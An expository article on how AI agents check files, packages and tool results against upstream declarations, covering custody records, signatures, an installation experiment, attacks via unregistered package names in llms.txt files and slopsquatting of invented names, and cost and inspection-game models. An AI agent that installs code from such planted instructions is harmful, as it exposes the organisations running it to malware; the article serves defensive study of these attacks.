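# AI agents that verify what they receive: checking artifacts, data and tool results against what upstream parties declared

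## What it means for an agent to check what it receives

Before acting on a file, a software package or a report, an AI agent checks it by comparing it with the description that came with it. The description may be a version number, a list of contents or another agent's note that the tests passed. People who handle evidence and freight worked out how to make such comparisons long before there was software to do it.

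Chain of custody comes from the law of evidence. If police take a bag of white powder from a car, officers, drivers, storeroom staff and chemists will all have handled it by the time a jury sees it months later. The court has to be able to tell whether the exhibit is the same bag, so each holder records receiving it and passing it on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *chain of custody*, defines the practice as documenting each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. The legal requirement behind it is Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), under which whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what they claim it is.

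According to the NIST/NIJ *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), a proper custody record should include at least a unique identifier, the number of items, a short description, the name of everyone who collected or received the item, the time of each movement, the storage locations and the reason for holding it. Of the 1,443 people the committee surveyed, nearly all of them evidence handlers, 96% said their organization's custody records included transfers, but only 66% said the records included the reason for a transfer.

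The committee warns that a gap in the chain can make an item useless in court, but American judges are often more lenient. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the usual position that gaps normally affect how much weight the evidence carries, not whether the jury sees it, and added that the prosecution need not call everyone who handled the evidence. In a federal appeals opinion on FindLaw, the judges presume that police did not tamper with an exhibit in their storage unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption has some basis, since evidence rooms have procedures, logs and staff who can testify. An agent that uses whatever it receives extends the same presumption to every sender, including senders nobody knows anything about.

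A receiving clerk in a warehouse checks the contents of a shipment against its manifest, the sender's list of what is in it. *Shipping, Receiving, and Inventory Clerks*, O*NET OnLine's US government profile of an occupation with about 862,000 workers in 2024, lists this comparison first among the tasks. Clerks also record damage and discrepancies and contact the other party to resolve them. *Job description Freight Receiver Clerk in Manitoba*, from Canada's Job Bank, includes rejecting damaged goods. A custody log would miss much of what the clerk catches. If a pallet leaves the factory with 38 cartons and a manifest for 40, every driver along the way can sign for one pallet in good faith, and the log will contain no errors.

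Well-run evidence rooms combine chain-of-custody records with a check of each item against its manifest. The NIST/NIJ Evidence Management Steering Committee describes an intake process in which a custodian examines the packaging and seals, then compares the label with the paperwork and the electronic record. A misspelling such as "backpak" can pass. A package whose label lists one one-dollar bill when the electronic record lists two cannot, and the custodian should have the authority to refuse it. The collector then makes the correction, partly because a custodian who alters the packaging becomes another link in the chain. An agent pipeline needs a similar step that compares what arrived with the sender's description before anything uses it, then records what it compared and what it found.

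### Agents, handoffs and declarations

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "agent" to mean a system built on a large language model that selects and carries out actions through a harness. The harness is the program around the model that sends it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. They note that "harness" has no settled definition, and theirs excludes the model's weights and the environment in which the agent works, such as the code it is editing.

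The harness strongly affects what a model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a 50-task coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. So "this agent checks its inputs" describes a model and a harness together. The model may choose to run a comparison, or the harness may run it every time. Gertler and colleagues say that instructions alone do not guarantee the check, because a model can fail to follow them, so a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) likewise recommends using ordinary code to find where an agent's claims differ from the real state.

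An example makes the other terms easier to explain. A company wants a weekly report on its suppliers' prices. A collecting agent copies 10,000 price records from the suppliers' websites and sends them, with a manifest, to a cleaning agent, which removes duplicates and puts the dates into one format. A coding agent takes the cleaned records, installs software packages from a public registry (an online collection of reusable code that programmers can download) and builds a reporting program. A deploying agent releases the program to the company's staff.

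The whole series is a pipeline. A handoff occurs when one step's output becomes the next step's input. An artifact is anything handed over as a file, which here covers the records, the packages and the finished program. A declaration is anything the upstream party states about an artifact, including its contents, its origin or how someone made it. The manifest and a package's version number are both declarations.

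Some declarations rest on cryptographic digests or signatures. A digest, which lawyers call a hash value, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes, and changing any byte changes the digest. According to the committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), if the digests of an original and a copy differ, the copy is not identical, and if they match, the two files are very unlikely to differ. A signature shows that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes. It works like the fragile tape on an evidence bag, which the collector initials and dates and which tears if anyone opens the bag. A signature likewise reveals changes to a file but does not prevent them.

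An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact identified by its digest. The collecting agent might attest that the file with a certain digest holds 10,000 records from six named websites. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. *AI Identity* (2026) separates provenance from credentials, which cover what a party is allowed to do, and applies it both to the agent (its model, training data and deployer) and to what the agent produces.

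With those words in hand, the three handoffs in the example look like this:

| Handoff | What arrives | What the sender declares |
|---|---|---|
| To the cleaning agent, from the collecting agent | A file of price records and its manifest | 10,000 records; five fields in each (product, supplier, price, currency, date); the source websites; the week of collection; the file's digest |
| To the coding agent, from the cleaning agent and the package registry | The cleaned records and several software packages | For the records: how many remain, and what the cleaning agent removed or changed. For each package: its name, version, publisher and digest, and the other packages it needs |
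| To the deploying agent, from the coding agent | The reporting program | The version of the source code; the packages inside the program; the build steps; which tests passed, and when |

The "when" at the end of the last row is easy to overlook. *Soei* (2026), a paper on keeping records of what software agents do, lists questions that a pipeline should make it possible to answer, including whether the evidence that a change works is newer than the change. If the coding agent ran its tests and then edited the program again, the test results are genuine but apply to the earlier version.

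Senders can also declare what they did not check. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, propose attaching a short record to each artifact that passes between agents. Their sample record, for a software design document, names the agent that produced the document, gives as evidence that the agent validated it against the project's schema, and lists "dependency X not version-checked" under unresolved matters. That last field may be the most useful, since it shows the receiver where checking is most likely to find a problem. The proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it, but they observe that in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two well-known multi-agent systems for writing software, one agent's output becomes the next one's input with limited checking of its meaning.

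An agent also relies on work done before the last handoff. The deploying agent never opens the price records, but the program it releases depends on their accuracy. V and colleagues trace this worry to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who pointed out that anyone running a compiled program also relies on the compiler that produced it. Until recently, a person was usually at the end of the chain and could catch some upstream errors. This safeguard was imperfect. A person was present in every work session that *Soei* examines, but about one in four of the sessions that changed code still ended without verification. When agents merge and deploy without approval at each step, they lose this safeguard entirely.

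### Four questions about one file

"Does it match?" sounds like a single question. For any artifact it is at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Are these the same bytes that the sender sent?
2. Who vouches for them?
3. Do the contents fit the description?
4. Are the contents true, or safe to use?

The easiest check is whether a file's bytes are the same as those declared. The receiver computes the file's digest and compares it with the declared one, which gives an almost certain answer but only to that question. The notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* give the example of data copied from a defendant's hard drive. Matching digests show that the copy is exact, but the defendant can still dispute having put the information on the drive.

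A party vouches for an artifact by signing it, which ties the bytes to a key. The signature ties them to a person or company only if the receiver already knows whose key it is. Offline, a brand name often identifies the source. The Federal Rules of Evidence accept a commercial label as authentic without further proof, on the ground that the risk of forgery is minimal and trademark infringement carries serious penalties. That reasoning applies poorly to a package registry, where someone can publish code under a name one letter away from a famous one.

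A matching digest and a valid signature don't show that the contents fit their description. Suppose the collecting agent had stopped early, saved 9,400 records, and then signed both that file and a manifest listing 10,000. The digest would match and the signature would be valid, but 600 records would be missing. Only a receiver that counts the records would find the mismatch. A mismatch is any difference between what arrived and what was declared, whether caused by error or attack. Counting works here because the manifest gives a number. If the declaration were vaguer, the wrong contents could pass more easily. Labels in evidence rooms have the same problem. The NIST/NIJ Evidence Management Steering Committee accepts "miscellaneous toiletries" as a description of a package but rejects "miscellaneous items" as too general.

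The receiver has to look beyond the declaration to find out whether the contents are true or safe. An unbroken chain of custody shows that the powder in court is the same powder found in a car, but not whether it is cocaine. The prosecution in *Melendez-Diaz* relied on laboratory certificates to prove that disputed point, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to confront the analysts who wrote them. Similarly, according to the notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, authenticating a spreadsheet establishes only that it came from the computer, and the other side may still object that the figures are unreliable.

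Courts also require stronger proof of reliability than of authenticity. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describes the existing authenticity test as mild, since an item passes if a reasonable person could believe it is what its proponent says. Under the committee's draft Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence that no expert presents, the proponent would have to show that the output is more likely than not reliable. The committee expects that to be hard without an expert, because someone has to establish the error rate and show that the underlying data is sufficient and unbiased. Reliability is similarly harder for an agent to check. An agent can compare a digest instantly, but judging whether a dataset is right may take knowledge that isn't available anywhere in the pipeline.

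The price records show how a file can pass the easier tests and still do harm. This time the collecting agent finishes its work. The digest the cleaning agent computes matches the manifest, and the signature is valid for the collecting agent's key. The file holds 10,000 records with all five fields, every collection date falls in the right week, and the web addresses belong to the named suppliers. But 1,200 of the prices are out of date because one supplier stopped updating its website a year ago. The manifest is still accurate, since it described the records as prices shown on the suppliers' websites. To catch the error, the cleaning agent would need something from outside the handoff, such as a recent invoice from that supplier.

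## How often agents check what they install

By default, coding agents almost never check software before installing it. Across 1,920 trials in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave agents a copy of a real project and asked them to install it. Before deciding whether to install, the agent opened a file that could have helped it establish where the software came from in 9 trials (0.5%). No agent ran a command that would have verified anything.

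### The experiment

Shan studied three research software projects from supercomputing (faasm, mpi4py and envpool) and three from quantum computing (qutip, covalent and grisp). Shan drew them at random from a list of 87, using a recorded seed and subject to screening rules. Before the first trial, Shan pre-registered the full plan, including the scoring rules and the main statistical test.

Shan then made nine copies of each project. Most copies contained provenance signals, which are files that a project publishes so that users can check where its software comes from. The four kinds were signatures, attestations, a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a channel declaration. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the software's components, and a channel declaration lists the project's official accounts and websites.

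| Copy | What Shan added | Trials | Trials in which the agent opened a signal before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 384 | 0 |
| SBOM | A valid SBOM, with a link from the README | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | A signature from an identity that the copy's own files list | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong issuer | A signature from an identity they do not list | 192 | 1 |
| Attestation | A signed statement of how the release came about | 192 | 4 |
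| Attestation, wrong issuer | The same statement from an unlisted identity | 192 | 0 |
| Channel declaration | A security file naming the official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals | All of the valid signals together | 192 | 0 |
| Conflicting metadata | Contradictions found in the project's real metadata | 192 | 1 |

Three models did the installing. Shan ran 1,200 trials on consumer hardware with Qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small model with downloadable weights. Claude Sonnet 5, a typical default in commercial coding tools, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest current hosted model, had 360 trials each. Each model worked in two harnesses, one that required approval before every command and one that ran commands directly. Neither harness included a verification step.

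Every trial ran in a fresh container with no network access, which logged the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. Shan scored the trials from those logs, so an agent's statement that it had verified a signature did not count. Neither did reading the README or opening a signal after the installation had run. If an agent opened nothing and refused to install, Shan treated the refusal as caution and scored the trial as negative.

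### Opening a signal and checking it

A signature file is a block of characters that looks much the same whether it is valid or forged, so opening it tells an agent little more than that a signature exists. To check it, the agent has to run a program that tests the signature against the release and the signer's public key, then see whether the project lists that key as its own. Shan counted a check only if the log held both the command and its result, and found none in the 2,114 completed trials, which include a later supplement with other models. Reading an SBOM or a channel declaration comes closer to checking it, but the agent would still have to compare the contents with something.

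The wrong-issuer copies are signed by someone the project does not name, so they look like a forged or hijacked release to anyone who checks. Agents fetched the signature or key in 2 of 192 trials with a correctly signed release and in 1 of 192 with a wrongly signed one. For attestations, the counts were 4 and 0. No agent reached the step where the difference becomes visible, so the experiment does not show whether agents would have understood it.

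The nine positive trials show little pattern. Attestations account for four of them, but their 95% interval (0.8% to 5.2%) overlaps slightly with the control's (0% to 1.0%), although Shan describes attestations as the only signal whose interval lies entirely above the control's. The copies with all four signals, including attestations, produced no positive trials. The pre-registered test compared 8 positives in 1,344 trials with planted signals against 0 in 384 control trials and found no measurable effect (p = 0.50). The low rate is more informative than this comparison, because the control copies had no planted signals to open and were almost certain to produce no positives.

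All nine trials came from Sonnet, and at least seven came from a single project, faasm. Faasm has no Python packaging files, which Shan notes may change how an agent explores it, so some of these agents may have come across a signal while working out how to install it. Six of the nine went on to install, and the other three ran out of turns or produced unreadable output first. In four more Sonnet trials, the agent opened a signal only after installing.

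Asking for approval did not help. The harness with the approval step produced 3 positive trials in 960, against 6 in 960 for the one without. The approver was a script that granted all 4,498 requests, so the comparison tests whether pausing for permission prompts an agent to look more carefully, and apparently it does not. Shan did not test whether a person would have refused some of those requests. The comparison was worth making because Bagmar and Saraf had earlier found that the harness, as well as the model, affects whether an agent detects an attack during installation.

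### How far the result reaches

The 0.5% figure depends heavily on Qwen, the weakest model, which ran 62% of the trials and typically finished in two turns, too few to find a signal. Without Qwen, the rate is still only 9 in 720, or about 1.3%.

The trials of Sonnet, the only model that looked at the signals at all, have a different weakness, because 156 of the 360 ended at the 30-turn limit or in malformed output. These cut-offs could have hidden a look at the signals before installation in at most 33 trials, since an installation command had already run in the other 327.

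The container's lack of network access matters more. Most installation commands failed because the agent could not download the other packages a project needed, so Shan scored the decision to install, regardless of whether it worked. Shan also does not report whether the container had a program such as GnuPG, which checks the kind of signature these releases carried. Without one, an agent could not have completed a signature check, and it had no way to download the program. It could still have tried, and the command log would have recorded the attempt. It could also have used Python, which the installer needs anyway, to compute the release file's digest and compare it with the one in the attestation. Missing tools are therefore a poor explanation for why no agent attempted a check.

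How much a check would have achieved here is also debatable. The signatures covered an archive of the source code, but the agent installed from a project folder that someone had given it. The file listing the project's keys was in the same folder, so anyone able to tamper with the code could have replaced the keys too. An agent might also reasonably trust a folder from its user more than a package it found on a public registry. Signals to check are rare in this field as well. Shan had earlier examined 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects by hand and found that two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none had an SBOM. An agent that never looks for these signals will seldom miss any, but that habit is a problem with projects that do publish them.

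The biggest limitation is that Shan used one fixed prompt per harness, which asked the agent to install a project. The trials are therefore good evidence of what these agents do by default, but very weak evidence of what they can do, since a model that never runs a signature check unprompted may run one correctly when asked. The trials also had no human baseline, and plenty of programmers presumably install software without checking its signature.

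Shan concludes that verification has to be part of the harness, because neither the model nor the approval step did it. That may well be right, but this experiment does not establish it. No harness in the study performed a check and no prompt asked for one, so it is equally possible that adding one sentence to the prompt would solve most of the problem. Gertler and colleagues give a better reason to put verification in the harness, which is that ordinary code outside the model runs every time, while a model can fail to follow an instruction.

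### More capable models and the cost per trial

To see whether stronger models behave differently, Shan ran a supplementary test of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6. The first two were their vendors' most capable generally available models at the time, and the third was a leading model with downloadable weights. Shan tested them only on the control copies and the copies with all four signals. Fable completed 50 of its 72 planned trials before the study reached its $100 spending cap.

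| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder:14b | 1,200 | 0 | No charge (local hardware) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.014 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | $0.048 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 0 | $0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.103 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | $1.001 |

Shan writes, "Price did not buy verification." This accurately describes the table, but the supplement had little chance of showing anything else. Half of its planned trials used control copies, which contained no planted signal. Fable opened no signals, but Sonnet, the one model that opened them repeatedly, also scored 0 out of 36 on the copies with all four signals, so these results don't separate the two. GPT-5.6 also had 36 trials with signals present, and a score of 0 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Fable was more cautious than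 Sonnet about installing, declining in 6 of its 50 trials compared with Sonnet's 4 of 360.

Shan also divides each model's total cost by its number of positive trials, which gives $4.11 for Sonnet and $3.45 for Kimi. These figures are the cost of running an agent repeatedly until it happens to open a signal, not the price of a check. Shan did not measure the cost of a harness that verifies every installation, which would be quite different.

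### Unowned names in company documentation

Outside the laboratory, agents often fetch packages by name from a public registry. An August 2026 investigation examined this case through llms.txt files, which many websites now publish to give AI agents a short version of their documentation, often including installation commands. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found 8,265 of these files across 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of these files, 120, each on a different site, referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

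Such names become outdated or wrong when a company renames a package, lets a domain expire or mistypes a command, and the instruction stays online. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers as a team from Pandex and gives somewhat different counts of 8,565 files and 237 outdated or mistaken references.

The researchers registered some of the free names and published harmless packages that contacted them when installed. TechRadar reports that a Fortune 500 company's systems responded in less than an hour, and that a few dozen more responses followed. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* that the packages also logged which process had started each installation, which is how the researchers identified Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Tom's Hardware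 mentions one case in which someone had already used the same method to distribute real malware.

These installations happened at real companies, with a working network and a public registry, so they provide some of the evidence that Shan's sealed containers could not. We can't calculate an installation rate from them, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

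They also show that an agent can compare the wrong things. The package name in the command exactly matched the one in the supplier's official documentation, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem. The agent needed to check whether the supplier controlled that name on the registry.

### Package names that models invent

Language models occasionally write code that calls for a package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the invented name to get malicious code onto the machine of anyone who follows the suggestion. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and compared the package names in their answers with PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Spracklen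 and colleagues had put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open-weight model in the newer group, DeepSeek V3.2, invented names about as often as the commercial models. None of the five improved on the best of the older models, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%.

Those figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In November 2026, Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries and removed cases where the model's code was correct but looked wrong, such as packages that have a different name in code. These corrections lowered the rates by about a fifth.

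All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of every model, although the registries block some of them. According to Churilov, finding such names costs about $1,160 in model fees. People registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the 25 carried malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

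Agents that can look packages up should do better, but Churilov did not test them. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself. This accidental check stops working as soon as someone registers the name.

That may already be common for smaller models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models that run locally and reports that half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's method would leave such names out because it treats any package that existed when the model named it as real. The 3.6% to 5.0% range may therefore understate how often models suggest a package nobody should install. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* adds a second layer of checks for existing names. Combined with retries and a switch to another model when the first one failed, it led to code free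 of invented packages for 76% of 300 test prompts.

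## Deciding which handoffs are worth checking

Agents rarely check what they receive, but checking everything would not necessarily be better. Every check uses resources, and some checks stop valid work. Whether a handoff is worth checking depends on how often mismatches occur there, how much damage they do, how reliable the check is, and whether anyone might cause a mismatch on purpose.

### Arguments for and against routine checking

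The main argument for routine checking is that errors become harder to find as they spread. According to *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), an early factual error reaches later outputs through the context that builds up from agent to agent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured the effect in a pipeline that wrote financial reports from company filings. One agent extracted figures, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote the report, and a fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings.

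Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output and had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the analysis. GPT-4o is an old model, but a stronger one helps only partly. The best of the five models they tried found 87.0% of the errors at the first stage, and a model can't notice a wrong figure that is plausible for the company unless it has the filings.

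They then compared three versions of the pipeline. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived into the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check at every handoff, 16.2%. The end check could hardly have reduced the number of errors, because it could flag them but not correct them or rerun the pipeline. A better comparison uses a simple program that matched the numbers at each stage against the correct values. It found 91.9% of the errors in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the final report. Checking early helps, but by less than the first comparison suggests. Both the program and the checkpoints had the correct values, which real pipelines often lack.

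Singh and Pawar advise checking the first handoff before any other, because the checkpoint there caught 75.4% of the errors. But catching an error did not always remove it. After the first checkpoint, 70.2% of the errors were still present in the second agent's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked pipeline. The difference was larger after the second checkpoint, where 24.6% of the errors remained, compared with 65.9% in the unchecked pipeline. The second checkpoint therefore seems more valuable than their advice implies.

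Early checks also make errors easier to fix and trace. If the cleaning agent in the price example finds 600 records missing, it can ask the collecting agent for them, but if the company's buyers find the gap after using the reports for a month, they may have to revisit a month of purchases. If the records were complete when the cleaning agent received them but not when the coding agent did, the company knows they were lost between those two points.

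The strongest evidence against routine checking concerns false alarms. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tests a system made by Elina's own company. The system uses fixed rules and no language model to compare each handoff with a contract. In one demonstration, it blocks an invoice because an agent applied a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. For the main experiment, Elina planted errors in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims. The system could stop the work in 174 runs and stopped 94. Elina reviewed every halt by hand and found that 35 were false alarms, about a fifth of the 174 runs.

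Defects in the checking rules caused those false alarms. Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, even when it is wrong. When Elina counted halts with no link to a verified defect as failed work, the checked version did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows. The first version of the paper had reported improvements in all six because three of the scoring programs gave full marks to any early halt, even if it had prevented nothing. Elina has since corrected the rules but has tested the corrections only on saved outputs.

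Checks take time and can duplicate one another. If three agents in a row verify the same file, the second and third checks add little unless the file could have changed in between. A passed check can also mislead, for instance if someone takes a matching digest to mean that the prices in the file are current.

### When a check pays for itself

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple rule for when a factory should inspect the parts it buys in his book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with his examples. Suppose that inspecting a part costs k₁, that a defective part costs k₂ to put right once it is inside the finished product, and that a share p of parts are defective. Not inspecting a part then costs p × k₂ on average, so the factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if p is smaller. The cost of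 replacing a defective part doesn't affect the choice, because the factory has to replace it either way.

In one example, a television maker pays $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set that contains a bad one. Testing every circuit saves money if more than 1% are defective. Only 0.015% were, yet the company tested them all, which wasted almost $18 on each television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store can check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even point is 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions contain mistakes, so the store should check them all.

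Inspecting only some of the parts doesn't help under this rule because the expected net benefit of inspection is the same for each one. If one part is worth inspecting, so are the rest. This no longer holds if the parts differ or if inspecting one reveals something about the others. For example, a bad record in a file may be a reason to examine the rest of the file more closely.

The rule also requires a stable defect rate. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process has not changed. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually let factories end 100% inspection, but Papadakis analyzed several manufacturing cases and found that some needed it indefinitely.

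Another of Deming's assumptions fits agents badly. He supposed that a final test would catch any product with a defective part, so a missed defect cost only the repair. A report full of out-of-date prices can pass every test in the pipeline, and then the cost is whatever the company loses by relying on it. Checks on agents' inputs are also less reliable than a test of a circuit. Allowing for both, a check is worth running when

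p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · F

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Mismatch rate: the share of handoffs with a harmful mismatch | 0.001 |
| d | Detection rate: the share of those mismatches that the check catches | 0.9 |
| L | Loss that catching one mismatch prevents | $500 |
| c | Cost of running the check once | $0.05 |
| f | False-alarm rate: the share of sound handoffs that the check flags | 0.01 |
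| F | Cost of dealing with one false alarm | $5 |

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The company saves L only when a mismatch is present (p) and the check catches it (d). The right side is the cost of running the check, which the company pays at every handoff, plus the average cost of false alarms on sound handoffs. Mismatches that the check misses appear on neither side because they cost the same whether or not the check runs. If the check catches every mismatch and never raises false alarms, the formula becomes Deming's rule.

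With the example values, the benefit is 0.001 × 0.9 × $500 = $0.45 per handoff, and the cost is $0.05 + 0.999 × 0.01 × $5, or about $0.10. The check would break even if a mismatch cost about $111. For a draft memo where a mismatch costs $20, the same check wouldn't be worth running, because it would prevent an average of less than two cents of loss per handoff. For a handoff that leads to a deployment where a mismatch costs $50,000, it would prevent an average of $45. A single policy for a whole pipeline is therefore usually a poor one.

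The mismatch rate is often the hardest value to estimate. In the example, the check is worth running if more than about one handoff in 4,500 has a harmful mismatch, but a company that has never checked would have to do so for a while to learn whether its own rate is above that. The cost c also needs measuring, because Shan's costs per trial were for entire installation attempts, which included almost no checking.

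Comparing digests costs so little that these estimates hardly matter. Suppose a comparison costs a hundredth of a cent, catches every altered file and never raises a false alarm. If one file in a thousand arrives altered, the check breaks even when accepting an altered file costs ten cents. In practice, a false alarm can occur when a publisher legitimately replaces a file and nobody updates the recorded digest, but this is rare enough that a pipeline can compare digests wherever it has a trustworthy one. The comparison catches only altered bytes, so the receiver still has to decide separately whether counting the records is worthwhile.

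### Why most flags are false alarms

In the example, ten of 10,000 handoffs have a mismatch. The check catches 90% of mismatches, so it flags nine of the ten. It also wrongly flags 1% of sound handoffs, which is about 100 of the other 9,990. Only 8% of the roughly 109 flags therefore point to a real mismatch.

People tend to be surprised that an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Axelsson then describes a small computer network that records a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector catches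 every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

A check can be worth running even if most of its flags are false. In the example, each real catch saves $500 and comes with about 11 false alarms, which cost $55 to deal with. But the formula assumes that somebody acts on every real flag, and Axelsson believes that too many false alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all of them. If a reviewer spends $5 looking at each flag but wrongly dismisses four out of five real ones, the benefit falls from $0.45 to $0.09, which is less than the check costs.

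False alarms also add up along a pipeline. With ten checkpoints that each flag 1% of sound handoffs, nearly 10% of sound runs would trigger at least one alarm, assuming the checkpoints err independently. If every alarm halts the work, the company may do better with fewer or more precise checkpoints.

### Attackers who respond to the checks

The formula treats mismatches as accidents that happen at a steady rate. But an attacker can watch what a company checks and adapt, so the mismatch rate depends partly on the checking policy. Economists and arms-control researchers study this situation with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

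*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard inspection game, in which each inspection has a cost and each offender caught earns the inspector a reward. In equilibrium, the crime rate equals the cost divided by the reward, so a harsher penalty doesn't reduce crime and only lets inspectors inspect less often. If crime drops below that rate, inspecting costs more than it earns on average, so inspectors stop and crime returns. In the paper's simulations of finite populations, high penalties do suppress crime, because random fluctuations can eliminate it.

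A company that applied the formula to attackers could fall into the same cycle. After a year without a malicious package, it might lower its estimate of p, decide that packages are no longer worth checking, and stop. But the rate may have been low because attackers knew about the check. For threats like this, the company should commit to a policy in advance instead of revising it whenever the recent count is low.

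If checking everything is too expensive, a company can check a random share q of handoffs and hope to deter attackers. Suppose an attacker gains G if the attack succeeds and loses B if caught. The chance of being caught is q · d, so attacking does not pay if

q · d > G / (G + B)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for states that might violate an arms-control treaty. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version, a caught offender keeps the gain, so the threshold is gain divided by penalty. Avenhaus's condition suits most handoffs better, because an attacker gains nothing from a package that never runs.

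A data supplier could save $1,000 by sending a shortened file but would lose a contract worth $9,000 if caught. Cheating is unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught is above 0.10, which is $1,000 divided by $10,000. If each check has a 0.9 chance of detecting a shortened file, the company needs to check just over one delivery in nine, provided the supplier cannot tell which ones it will check.

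The same policy fails against anonymous attackers. Someone who uploads a malicious package from a throwaway account loses perhaps $10 when the registry closes it. If a successful attack is worth $1,000, q · d would have to exceed 0.99 to deter the attacker. Even checking every package would not achieve that, because the check catches only 90% of attacks. It would still block those 90%, whereas checking one package in nine would block only 10%. The attacker can also open a new account and try again, and would have a 99% chance of getting at least one of two packages past the one-in-nine policy. Sampling therefore makes sense for known senders with something to lose, and full checking makes more sense for anonymous senders. Some anonymous attackers also have something to lose, such as an account they spent years building trust in, but the receiver usually has no way to know.

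Random checks also need to be unpredictable. Avenhaus discusses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to the model, inspections were about as frequent as they should be, but habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. Avenhaus also reports that inspectors should concentrate on the places where violations are more profitable. In a pipeline, a package that will run with access to passwords needs more checking than one that only formats dates.

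A fixed budget of checks creates a different weakness, because an attacker who can count the checks can wait until they run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, facing an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule and announces the probabilities, the opponent obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then violates them in every remaining period that offers a reward. With one inspection for two periods, and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should inspect in the first period only a third of the time, since doing so leaves the second period unguarded. A checkpoint that stops after its first 500 checks each day is exposed in the same way if an attacker learns the limit.

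False alarms also weaken deterrence. In Avenhaus's model, they hurt inspected parties who have obeyed the rules, which makes obeying less attractive and raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a recipient keeps rejecting a supplier's accurate files, the supplier has less reason to keep them accurate.

### Checking at the end or along the way

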